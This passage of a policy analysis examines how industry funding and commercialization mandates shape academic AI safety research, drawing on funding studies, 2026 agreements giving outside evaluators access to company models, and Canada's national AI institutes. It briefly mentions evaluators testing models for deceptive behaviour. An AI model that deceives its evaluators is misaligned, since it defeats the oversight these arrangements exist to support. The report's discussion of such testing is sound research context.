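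The British results suggest that the same mandate could have opposite effects on different AI labs. It might bring a theoretical group its first useful company project, but push an applied group that already works closely with companies past the point where more partnerships help. The results concern total publications, though, and a lab could publish more papers every year while doing less safety work.

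### What happened when federal money fell

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to academics when federal funding falls. It opens with a case from 2004, when the US government cut the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research.

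Their study comes closest to a natural experiment. Using grant records from 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017, they found 61 research fields in which federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40% and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 people who had depended on one of these fields for most of their funding with about 16,700 people in fields without a large cut.

Academics did not choose these cuts, which did not seem to result from scientific decline. Agencies often made them because of an unexpected shortfall or because another programme had received more money. A researcher who lost funding this way was therefore not necessarily less talented, or more interested in companies, than one who kept it.

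Babina and colleagues used an event study that counted the year of each cut as year zero and compared affected and unaffected researchers in each of the five years before and after it. If both groups published 10 papers a year before the cut, and the affected group then published 8 while the other published 11, the estimated effect would be a loss of 3 papers a year, because the affected group would presumably have risen to 11 without the cut. The comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, so the team checked that they had not begun to diverge before the cut.

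They also found no change in patents and start-ups in the same technical areas across the wider economy, which suggests that the cuts had not simply hit technologies in decline. Effects were generally larger for people whose grants were at least two years old and who probably needed new money soon.

After a cut, the affected researchers' federal funding fell by about 28%, but their total funding fell by only 14%. Private money made up part of the difference. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that normally received some, although this estimate was only weakly significant. Its share of total funding rose by three percentage points, a much clearer result.

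Researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the loss was concentrated in basic research and highly cited work. The number of basic research papers fell by 26%, while the number of papers later cited in patents rose by 29%. Researchers' chance of being named on a patent in a given year roughly doubled, but the additional patents received fewer citations than usual. Their chance of working at a newly founded high-tech company fell by about 80%.

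Babina and colleagues think the best explanation for the lost papers and extra patents is that private funders attach conditions that federal agencies don't. Federal grants generally leave academics free to publish a discovery or build a company on it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for example, developed Google's original search algorithm as doctoral students on a federally funded project. A shortage of money alone would explain the lost papers but not the extra patents. A move from basic to applied research would explain the patents, but it should also have produced more start-ups.

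Companies that pay for research often want to own the results. One contract between NYU Langone Health and an unnamed company gave the company all rights to the results and made information about them confidential. The university could use the results only for its own academic, research and educational purposes. Across the data, more than 40% of patents that went to private firms went to the firm that had funded the research, compared with about 1.6% expected by chance.

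A government that wants academics to start companies may get fewer start-ups and more patents for existing companies if it cuts core funding and tells labs to replace the money with contracts. Babina and colleagues did not test a mandate that comes with new public money.

Their evidence on publications is also weaker than their evidence on patents and start-ups. They could count only biomedical papers, and the overall fall in publications was not statistically significant under some other reasonable ways of calculating the uncertainty, though the falls in basic and highly cited papers remained significant. "Private" funding also included non-profits, which may offer quite different terms from companies. The data on patents and start-ups covered computer scientists, but the team did not report separate results for them.

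### The topics sponsors choose

A 2018 review led by Alice Fabbri at the University of Sydney also found a shift towards saleable topics. It covered 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects research agendas, in industries including tobacco, drugs, food, mining, chemicals and alcohol, according to the university's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018).

Nineteen of the studies compared topics by sponsor and showed that companies favoured research on things they could sell. Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion* gives Fabbri's examples of medical companies, which tended to fund work on drugs and devices, and food companies, which preferred research on single nutrients to research on whole diets because a product with added vitamins is easier to sell than a general change in how people eat.

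These comparisons do not show that sponsorship changed any scientist's interests, because a food company may fund people who already study vitamins. Seven other studies in the review used internal company documents, which can reveal a sponsor's aims. They described companies promoting whole lines of research because the topics supported the companies' legal and policy positions. The remaining ten used surveys and interviews, in which researchers generally recognised that sponsors could influence their priorities.

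Some sponsors appear to have steered attention away from the harms of their own products. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri's group, of projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of poor health and only 10% with highly processed food. Exercise is a legitimate subject, but food companies have an obvious reason to prefer it to research on their own products.

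An AI company could similarly pay academics to study how criminals misuse chatbots while avoiding research on whether its own chatbot encourages dependence. This would redirect research within safety, so the change would not show up in a count of safety papers.

Sponsors can influence the design of a study as well as its subject. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of drug trials that found most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of itself. Few compared it with a competitor's drug that might have worked better. Academics who evaluate AI models face similar choices, and they can make a company look good by comparing its new model only with its old one.

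Lisa Bero told a workshop that sponsors' research agendas rarely matched public health needs, according to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies of such influence found academic agendas skewed towards private needs, while others found no significant effect.

It also raises a problem for most of this research. Studies usually look at academics with direct links to companies, but industry can also influence those without them. If companies make a topic fashionable and journals then favour it, academics without industry ties may follow. Comparing them with industry-funded colleagues will then make industry's influence look smaller than it is. This seems likely in AI, where many academics without a company contract still build their work around the companies'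 models.

### Applying the results to AI safety

Differences in funding may explain why one study found more publications and another found fewer. Scientists who patented were often already doing well, and contact with companies could add to their resources. Researchers who lost federal grants had depended on that money, and private funders replaced only part of it. Whether a mandate increases an AI lab's output may therefore depend on whether the government raises or cuts core funding.

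The evidence on openness is more consistent. German academics reported more publication bans as their industry funding rose, and American researchers produced more patents and fewer basic research papers when they turned to private funders. The contracts Babina and colleagues examined provide a simple explanation for both results. AI companies also have results they want to keep private, so these findings probably apply to safety research that uses their confidential data or unreleased models.

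The effect of the shift in topics on safety research is harder to infer. Azoulay and colleagues provide the best estimate of this shift for individual scientists, and it is modest. Some safety research can also be sold commercially, so a move towards commercial topics could help one safety group and hurt another.

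## Companies become funders, employers and suppliers of academic AI research, 2012 to 2026

Patents were central to many university biologists' ties with companies, but they matter less in AI. AI academics more often need resources from a company, such as computing power, trained models or user data, and their students may want to work there.

These ties grew after about 2012, when deep learning began to overtake older methods. In deep learning, a neural network learns patterns from large amounts of data, which favours whoever has the most data and computers. According to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, universities and companies had divided AI research between them for decades, but a few companies have begun to erase that division. In 2017, for example, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and companies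 put it to use almost at once. A company that leads in applied AI can therefore shape basic research too.

### Computing power and jobs

In a 2023 *Science* article, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured this change. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI doctorates from North American universities who went into industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
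| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |

Companies' hiring of AI academics rose eightfold from 2006. In 2021, companies' image-recognition models had, on average, 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and their count roughly indicates how much computing the model needs.

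These figures are now old, and some later ones suggest the opposite trend. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) examined 20,549 papers from two major AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. They found 1,919 with both academic and company authors. The share of joint papers rose from about 2018 to 2021 and then declined. These data cover only co-authorship, and academics can depend on a company's models without writing papers with its employees.

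The cost of computing can change what academic labs study, even without a contract with a company. Many of the researchers Ahmed's team interviewed had abandoned some lines of work because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete with industry, according to beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*. The same shortages could displace safety research, since some abilities and faults appear only in large models. A commercialization mandate might even help if it brought a lab a partner with spare computing power.

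Jobs are another possible source of influence. Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, points out that many doctoral students take company internships, often through their supervisors' contacts, and later work in industry. A supervisor might hesitate to publish something that could jeopardize those opportunities. The paper is an argument and has no data on how often this happens.

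### Who pays for AI papers

Companies directly fund a much smaller share of AI research than their lead in computing might suggest. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. Its funding data come from Scopus, a database that finds funders' names mainly in papers' acknowledgements. Gnewuch and Ruas checked the most frequent funders by hand and counted as a company any that was neither public nor non-profit. They then used software to search for those companies' names among the rarer funders.

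Companies funded 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded 10% on average, public or non-profit organisations funded 51%, and the remaining 39% had no named funder. A commercialization mandate attached to public funding could therefore affect far more research than companies fund.

The company figure is a minimum because authors sometimes forget to name a funder and the count leaves out free computing, models and data. NeurIPS, one of the field's most important conferences, was missing from the version of Scopus the team used. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that the drop after 2020 may partly reflect companies publishing on their own websites instead of at conferences.

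Mixed funding is a bigger problem for studying mandates. The three groups add up to 100%, so a paper funded by both a company and a government appears in only one of them, and a matching requirement produces such papers.

The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no named funder. This may be because companies choose academics who already do influential work. Companies also pay for widely used tools, such as the programming library PyTorch, and researchers who use a tool often cite the paper that introduced it.

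Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of publicly funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each. The h-index was 570 for company-funded papers and 893 for publicly funded ones, so a publicly funded paper needed 323 more citations to count as highly cited. Larger groups also tend to have lower percentages, because an h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers.

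The finding that company-funded research is "insular" also needs qualifying. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2% more than average, but publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each cited their own group even more disproportionately.

Still, the high citation counts suggest that company-funded work also influences academics who take no company money.

### Company money and AI ethics

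Companies have reason to care about academics who study the harms of AI. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies.

Abdalla and Abdalla defined an ethics researcher as anyone who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. This definition covers some safety research but leaves out much of the technical work. Of the 33 researchers whose funding they could establish, 19, or 58%, had received money from one of the companies at some point. They concluded that the companies could influence what these academics worked on.

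Their own tables also allow a comparison with other computer scientists.

| Academics at the four universities | Funding known | Had received company money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 149 | 77 | 52% |
| AI researchers | 83 | 48 | 58% |
| AI ethics researchers | 33 | 19 | 58% |

Ethics researchers were no more likely than AI researchers in general to have taken company money, so these figures provide no evidence that companies singled them out. It is also hard to tell from the figures whether the money changed anyone's research, because a small award ten years ago counts the same as a grant that pays for half a lab today. A better test would follow academics before and after their first company grant, much as the patent studies did with biologists.

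The 58% is uncertain because Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine who funded another 16 ethics researchers. The true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

With student funding and past jobs included, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had a financial tie to one of the companies, compared with 125 of 148 computer scientists overall. Researchers without such ties may be almost impossible to find for comparison at universities like these. But these four universities are among the richest and best connected in the world, and academics elsewhere may have far fewer ties.

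Abdalla and Abdalla give one example that is closer to the question of mandates. The Vector Institute, a public AI institute in Toronto, received about a third of its money from industry, and they observed that it had largely kept quiet about ethical problems its funders caused. They accepted that the funding might not explain this, but thought it unreasonable to assume that the risk of losing a third of the budget had no effect. People outside the institute can't easily tell whether it kept quiet out of caution or lack of interest.

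Abdalla and Abdalla also found that from 2015 to 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS had an organiser with a current or recent link to one of the companies. Organisers choose speakers and papers, so they have some influence over which questions a young field takes seriously. But someone who works on fairness at Google may also be an obvious choice to run a workshop on it.

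### Did AI research become narrower?

If companies pulled AI research towards their own interests, it might cover a smaller range of topics. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested this on the summaries of AI papers that researchers had posted to a public archive by August 2020. Their software identified topics, such as medical scans or online advertising, by grouping words that tended to appear together. They removed the vague topics and kept 557.

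They then measured how varied the papers were in several ways. One measure, the Rao-Stirling index, takes every pair of topics, multiplies three numbers together for each pair and adds up the results:

diversity = sum of (share of topic A × share of topic B × distance between A and B)

The distance between two topics is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose a field has only two topics, ethics and image recognition, with a distance of 0.8. If papers are split evenly between them, diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.20. If 90% of papers are about image recognition, diversity falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.07.

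On this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012, then levelled off in about 2017. "Stagnation" therefore describes the trend better than "narrowing", although diversity fell in some of the team's additional tests. The levelling-off doesn't show how much safety research was done, because that amount can grow while the overall mix of topics stays the same.

Papers with a company author covered a narrower range of topics than papers without one. The difference remained when Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, so the larger number of academic papers does not explain it.

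The evidence was weaker for individual organisations. The team compared 188 universities, companies and other bodies with at least 75 AI papers each, adjusting for how much each one published. Only five of their 18 estimates of the link between being a company and diversity were statistically significant. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, though the estimates for single organisations were very imprecise.

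Companies did relatively more research than academics on advertising, recommendation systems and the efficient use of computer chips, while academics did relatively more on health and on the ethical and legal implications of AI. But companies also did relatively more of one kind of safety research, on adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input to fool a model. This contrast fits the idea that commercial incentives redirect safety research from some topics to others, since a company has more reason to ask whether an attacker can break its product than whether it should sell the product at all.

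This comparison is between companies and universities, but a mandate is supposed to make them work together. In the conference papers that Yamauchi and Katsurai studied, academics led most of the collaborations, judging by who was first author. The content of joint papers did not differ significantly from that of the rest, so academics may keep control of the subject when they bring in a company.

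This evidence may not apply to Canadian or British institutes, because most of the universities with the most joint papers were Chinese and worked with partners such as Alibaba or Microsoft's Asian laboratory. A general comparison of content could also miss a shift in a subject as small as safety.

### Dependence on companies' models

Academics can choose their own subject and still rely on a company for the models they study. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, took a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 87 used a pre-trained model, which others can adapt after its developer has trained it on a large amount of data. Companies had made nearly all of these models. Academics working without company or non-profit co-authors used them just as often as company authors did, in 43 of 50 papers.

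The team also recorded the models, datasets and earlier results that mattered most to each paper. Companies' share of these was at least three times their share of papers in the field's main archive, where 13.3% of the 2022 papers had a company author. A few very popular models could account for much of the difference, since hundreds of academics may cite the same one. Aitken and colleagues say their results do not prove that companies have captured the field. Academics may use the models because they are good and often free.

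A company's influence over research that uses its models depends on the kind of access it gives academics. If an academic can download a model, she can examine its internal workings, change it and repeat her tests years later. The company decides whether to release the model and how much to disclose about its training, but has little practical control over the research after that.

If a company keeps a model on its own servers, an academic studies it by sending questions and receiving answers. The company can forbid some tests in its terms of use, close her account, or replace the model before anyone has checked her results. She usually cannot see what happens inside the model, which rules out much interpretability research. To study an unreleased model, or records of how people use a released one, she needs the company's permission, and the company can set conditions on publication.

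Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour and has an interest in wider access for evaluators, argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst risks, because companies may use a model internally long before they sell it. An evaluator who sees only the model also can't judge whether the company monitors it properly. An academic with an ordinary customer account has even less access.

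Kirkham argues that academics who rely on a company's data or systems may hold back because the company could withdraw access. Public funders can make this worse. Kirkham says that applicants for government grants in Britain and Australia are increasingly expected to name an industry partner, and that Microsoft Research was listed as a partner on more than £340 million of grants from Britain's engineering research council. An academic who has annoyed likely partners may therefore also find it harder to win public money.

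Kirkham proposes that funders choose projects first and find suitable companies afterwards. Academics would still have to work with industry, but would no longer need a company's goodwill to get the grant. Kirkham also proposes giving qualified academics a right to study large companies' systems through an independent process. Companies would object that outsiders could leak trade secrets, so the process would need confidentiality rules and someone to decide what counted as a secret.

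### Who can stop a report in 2026

Recent agreements between AI companies and outside evaluators indicate the terms on which companies share confidential information. The evaluators are specialist organisations, mostly outside universities, but an academic who wanted the same access would face the same questions about publication.

Until recently, companies could block a report's publication. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post describing the results (METR, 2026).

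Anthropic had the same power over a METR review of part of its August risk report. It could veto publication or redact any passage (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But even an unused veto can have an effect, because evaluators know about it while they write.

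Anthropic changed its terms in October and began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto them. Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious users or because it is commercially sensitive, as details of computing and training are. The team's six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

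OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

| Agreement | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the report |
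| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
| Anthropic's new terms for METR, October 2026 | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's pilot with four evaluators, November 2026 | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The OpenAI projects are limited in scope. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's tests for problems such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)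 praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

Companies had similar powers of deletion and delay at many American university research centres in 1990, but the newer agreements give readers a better chance of noticing when companies use them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of four AI companies, goes further by stating that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. Universities could ask for the right to make both kinds of disclosure in their own contracts, and a company would lose little by agreeing unless it had something to hide.

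A lab under a commercialization mandate may be in a weak position to negotiate with an AI company. METR can turn down a company's terms without losing government money, whereas an institute with a matching requirement may need the partnership to keep its grant. Such an institute might also not qualify as an independent evaluator. Anthropic says an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An institute that relied on an AI company for a large part of its required industry income would not meet that standard when evaluating that company.

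## Canada's national AI institutes take on commercialization targets, 2017 to 2026

Canada set up three public AI institutes to do research, gave them a commercialization mandate four years later, and then published figures on their performance. The institutes are Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Each has ties to a pioneer of modern AI: Richard Sutton at Amii, Yoshua Bengio at Mila and Geoffrey Hinton at Vector. Bengio is among the best-known scientists warning that advanced AI could threaten humanity, so at least one institute had a leader with strong reasons to protect safety research.

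### Research chairs first, company targets later

The federal government launched the C$125 million Pan-Canadian AI Strategy in March 2017, with CIFAR, a non-profit research organisation, running it. The national AI institutes worked with universities to recruit and keep leading researchers by offering them newly endowed chairs, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*.

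The institutes already worked with companies before the mandate. Abdalla and Abdalla found that Vector received about a third of its money from industry, and *National AI Institutes propel responsible AI commercialization across Canada* (Sandusky, 2023) reports that Mila has advised businesses since 2018. Because the institutes had always done some commercial work, comparing them before and after the mandate would show what happened when that work grew.

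In April 2021 the government renewed the strategy with $443.8 million over ten years and made commercialization one of its three pillars, alongside research talent and technical standards. CIFAR received $208 million, mostly for research chairs and training. Five industry clusters received $125 million to spread AI through sectors such as manufacturing. According to ISED, the department in charge, the three institutes received $60 million over five years to turn research into practical applications, help businesses develop and use AI, and encourage responsible use.

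The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Doubling commercialization funding to National Artificial Intelligence Institutes* (2025) estimates the cost of an election proposal to double this funding. Each institute could receive up to $20 million, or about $4 million a year, and doubling that for all three would cost $59 million by 2030. The officer saw only one uncertainty in the estimate, whether the institutes would have enough commercialization expenses to qualify for the full amount.

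An institute had to spend on commercialization to get the money. For example, if it could claim $4 million in a year but had only $3 million of eligible costs, it could not use the remaining $1 million to test chatbots for dangerous abilities.

This arrangement put less pressure on research than the 2018 French scheme, in which company contributions limited an institute's whole budget. A Canadian institute that did little commercial work would lose commercialization money, but its researchers could keep their chairs. The commercialization money was also the smaller of the two streams, averaging about $12 million a year for all three institutes combined, while CIFAR's share of the strategy averaged about $21 million.

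### What the institutes did for companies

Amii trained start-ups and placed its experts on companies' project teams, working with 95 companies in 2022–23. Mila helped small firms define a problem, design experiments and choose a model. It had 115 industrial partners in 2023, and its researchers had launched 50 entrepreneurial projects. Vector ran a programme for 175 small AI companies. It covered project management, hiring and intellectual property, and introduced the companies to investors.

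This work drew on researchers, although business advisers and engineers can do much of it and each institute has an industry team. Sandusky describes Mila's research experts advising companies, and ISED says Amii assigned students to help firms apply AI.

Some of the commercial work promoted responsible AI. For instance, Amii helped launch a course on AI governance for start-ups and small firms. Such training may make companies more careful, but it doesn't produce new knowledge about how AI systems fail.

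### The targets and the results

ISED's evaluation compares the institutes' results with the targets they had agreed with the government. Its cover is dated January 2025, but the evaluation includes work up to 31 March 2025 and results for the 2024–25 financial year, so the department must have finished it later.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from non-federal sources | 50% | Amii 47%, Mila 53%, Vector 52% |
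| Engagements with companies and other partners | 450 by 2026 | 907 in 2024–25 |
| Number of partners | 800 by 2026 | 713 |
| Partners reporting new or improved products, services or processes | 30–50% | Amii 100%, Mila 67%, Vector 79% |
| Partners reporting gains such as higher productivity or lower costs | 30–50% | Amii 86%, Mila 62%, Vector 75% |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 550 | 1,164 to 1,402 a year |
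| Projects on AI's societal implications | 2 a year | 14 to 25 a year |

Most of these targets were easy to meet. The institutes had twice as many engagements as required and published more than twice as many papers. A director whose institute has already reached twice the target has little reason to move a safety researcher onto company work to meet it.

The institutes had much less margin on the 50% target for outside income. All three were within three percentage points of it, and Amii missed it, with 47% of its income coming from outside the federal government. To reach the target without giving up federal money, Amii would have had to raise its outside income by about 13%, enough to match its federal funding.

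However, ISED counted provincial grants as non-federal revenue, along with industry contributions and service fees, so an institute could reach 50% without signing another company. In February 2026, for example, Quebec gave Mila $36 million to sustain its AI research (McLauchlan, 2026, *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*). But provinces can have commercial aims too. Alberta hopes the $50 million it gave Amii in July 2026 will lead to new jobs, Alberta-owned intellectual property and shorter waiting times (Kervin, 2026, *Alberta puts $50 million behind Amii's AI research*).

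A target of this kind could even make federal safety money awkward to accept. If an institute had $50 million from the federal government and $50 million from other sources, another $10 million in federal money for safety research would lower its non-federal share from 50% to about 45%. It would then have to find $10 million elsewhere to get back to the target. This may never have happened in Canada. ISED does not explain whether federal safety grants count towards the institutes' revenue, and it mentions no penalty for Amii's shortfall.

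Demand from companies could also have pulled researchers towards commercial work. Interviewees told ISED that small and medium-sized firms wanted more help than the institutes could provide, and some industry partners wanted more support with the later stages of bringing a product to market. With this much unmet demand, an institute could easily find another company for a willing researcher to advise.

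The figures on new products probably overstate the institutes' success. They come from the programme's own performance data, whereas in separate surveys only 53% of responding companies had developed at least one new AI solution after working with an institute. Even that share may be too high, because satisfied companies are more likely to reply, and only 20% of Amii's partners and 30% of Mila's and Vector's did.

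In the surveys, companies also reported which of their abilities the institutes had helped improve. Of those that answered, 64% named AI model development and 22% named AI ethics and governance.

### Safety was not among the outcomes

Appendix C of the federal evaluation lists the strategy's nine intended outcomes, which include more investment in commercialization, more collaboration, more trained specialists, and economic and social benefits for Canada. None mentions safety. The evaluation also contains no figure for safety papers, safety researchers or tests of AI systems, although Mila has counted its own safety papers.

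Projects on AI's societal implications are the closest category to safety research. The government asked the three institutes for a combined two a year and got at least seven times as many. This suggests academics were willing to do such work without much government encouragement. But the evaluators did not list the projects, and the category could include studies of AI's effect on employment as well as studies of whether chatbots give dangerous advice.

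A critic could reasonably argue that the targets reflected the government's priorities. None of them measured safety research, so the institutes could have halved it after 2021 and still met every target. Directors who hoped to renew their funding knew that the evaluation would include company engagements but not safety tests.

The evaluation also describes a shortage of money for work close to safety. CIFAR staff and others said that international cooperation, especially on responsible AI, had become essential, but the government had not fully planned or funded it. CIFAR and the participating institutions covered the cost from their own budgets. ISED recommended that officials look for dedicated funding for this work. The commercialization mandate didn't necessarily cause the shortage, but work without its own budget line can end up competing for money with everything else an institute does.

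Defenders of the Canadian model can point to the research chairs, which were funded separately from commercialization. Interviewees credited the chairs' flexible five-year funding with quick moves into AI safety. Between 2021–22 and 2023–24, the number of chairs rose from 113 to 129, and the number of active research teams at the institutes more than doubled, from 175 to 360. Research was therefore expanding while the commercial work grew.

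Chair holders also seem to have had a real choice about working with companies, since only 48% of those who answered ISED's survey had collaborated with the private sector. Of the same respondents, 42% said their research would not have happened at all without CIFAR's money.

But the evidence that chair holders moved into safety is thin. The evaluation mentions the shift only in a few bracketed words, without saying how many researchers moved or what they had worked on before. Everyone the evaluators interviewed was close to the programme. Of the 38 interviews, 15 were with chair holders or scientific advisers, 14 with leaders of the organisations that received the money, six with ISED managers and three with members of a CIFAR programme committee.

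ISED was also evaluating its own programme, through its audit and evaluation branch. The branch did report problems, including delays of more than a year in providing computing power and poor coordination between federal programmes. Its questions are a bigger problem than its independence, because they followed the strategy's official outcomes and did not cover whether safety research had grown or shrunk.

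The Canadian figures fit dilution of safety research better than displacement. The commercial work came with its own money, the chairs kept their funding, and the number of research teams grew. If the amount of safety research stayed the same, its share of the institutes' work would have fallen. But without a count of safety researchers before and after 2021, displacement remains possible, particularly among students and staff without the protection of a chair.

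### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The government began to reserve money for safety in its 2024 budget, which provided $50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute. The institute opened that November. ISED leads it, and the National Research Council, the federal science agency, carries out projects on government priorities such as cybersecurity. CIFAR received $27 million for a research programme open to academics (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*).

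The $50 million for safety averages $10 million a year, a little less than the $12 million a year that the three national institutes could receive for commercialization. But some of the safety money stays in government laboratories, and some goes to researchers outside the three institutes.

CIFAR's programme relies heavily on people from institutes with commercialization targets. Its founding co-directors were Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at Vector, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at Mila. Both held CIFAR chairs. Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, said at the launch that many Mila researchers were already working on safety. The mandate had evidently not driven safety researchers out, but nobody knows how many more there might have been without it.

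Papernot and Régis planned to begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and bias, before turning to the possibility that AI could threaten human survival. They also wanted to develop ways to test whether AI systems are robust, interpretable and unbiased, according to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*.

Commercial concerns influenced even the plans for this reserved money. The co-directors said they would choose research questions relevant to industry and keep in touch with companies through the three institutes' industry teams. Papernot called safety a "prerequisite" for adopting AI. Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, said the programme would help make Canada the top destination for secure AI adoption and attract global investment.

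This could redirect work within safety research. A programme that treats safety as a way to encourage adoption may favour research that reassures customers, such as how to protect hospital data, over research that might persuade people not to use a system at all.

There are good reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale. Deepfakes and privacy failures harm people now, so a programme with no commercial aims might well have started with them too. The co-directors took their initial priorities from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, and planned to make the results public. In November 2025 CIFAR launched safety networks on synthetic evidence in the legal system and on linguistic inequality, neither of which has an obvious corporate customer.

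The size of the grants may matter more. Lowey reports that individual projects would typically receive $100,000 for up to a year, while networks could receive up to $700,000 over two or three years. A year is long enough to run a well-defined test, but probably too short to persuade a professor to change fields or to support a doctoral student through a degree. A five-year chair is better for both, even though its holder has no obligation to study safety. The two work best together because the chair provides security and the grant gives the researcher a reason to choose safety.

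Computing power was also still scarce. Papernot said the government's $2 billion programme for AI computing was "really just keeping us afloat". Safety researchers who need more computing power than public facilities can provide may have to turn to companies, whatever the source of their grants.

### Bengio founds LawZero

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that develops AI systems designed to be safe from the start. Mila incubated it. LawZero hopes to build AI that can oversee agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own. It is a non-profit to protect its work from market and political pressures, according to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

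LawZero's founding is not clear evidence that Mila's commercialization mandate drew it away from safety research. Mila's founder apparently wanted a more sheltered place for safety research, but the market pressures he had in mind may have been those on AI companies, which need to sell products and satisfy investors. A university-based institute is also poorly suited to building large AI systems, with or without a mandate. Mila also helped LawZero get started, which would be surprising if it had lost interest in safety.

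LawZero also makes Mila's safety output harder to interpret. If five safety researchers left Mila for LawZero and continued the same work, anyone who studied only the institutes with commercialization mandates would record a loss of five, even though Canada would have as many safety researchers as before.

### The institutes ask for more commercial money

The institutes faced government pressure to commercialize, but they also sought money for it themselves. In July 2025 they and CIFAR asked the federal government for another $434 million, according to documents that Hemmadi obtained. The request included $186 million for research chairs, $108 million for commercialization and adoption, $75 million for a fund to invest in scientists' start-ups, and $65 million for administration. The two commercial items came to $183 million, almost as much as the amount for chairs.

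None of the four items was specifically for safety, perhaps because the safety institute already had its own budget. The institutes mainly argued that Canada was losing researchers, ideas and potential companies to other countries. They also reported that 1,856 firms had taken part in their commercialization programmes and contributed $37 million of their own money.

The request resembles what Cohen and colleagues found at American research centres in 1990, where the push to work with industry came mostly from academics and university administrators. But it can't show what the institutes would have wanted without commercialization targets, because after four years of them, their leaders knew what the government liked to fund.

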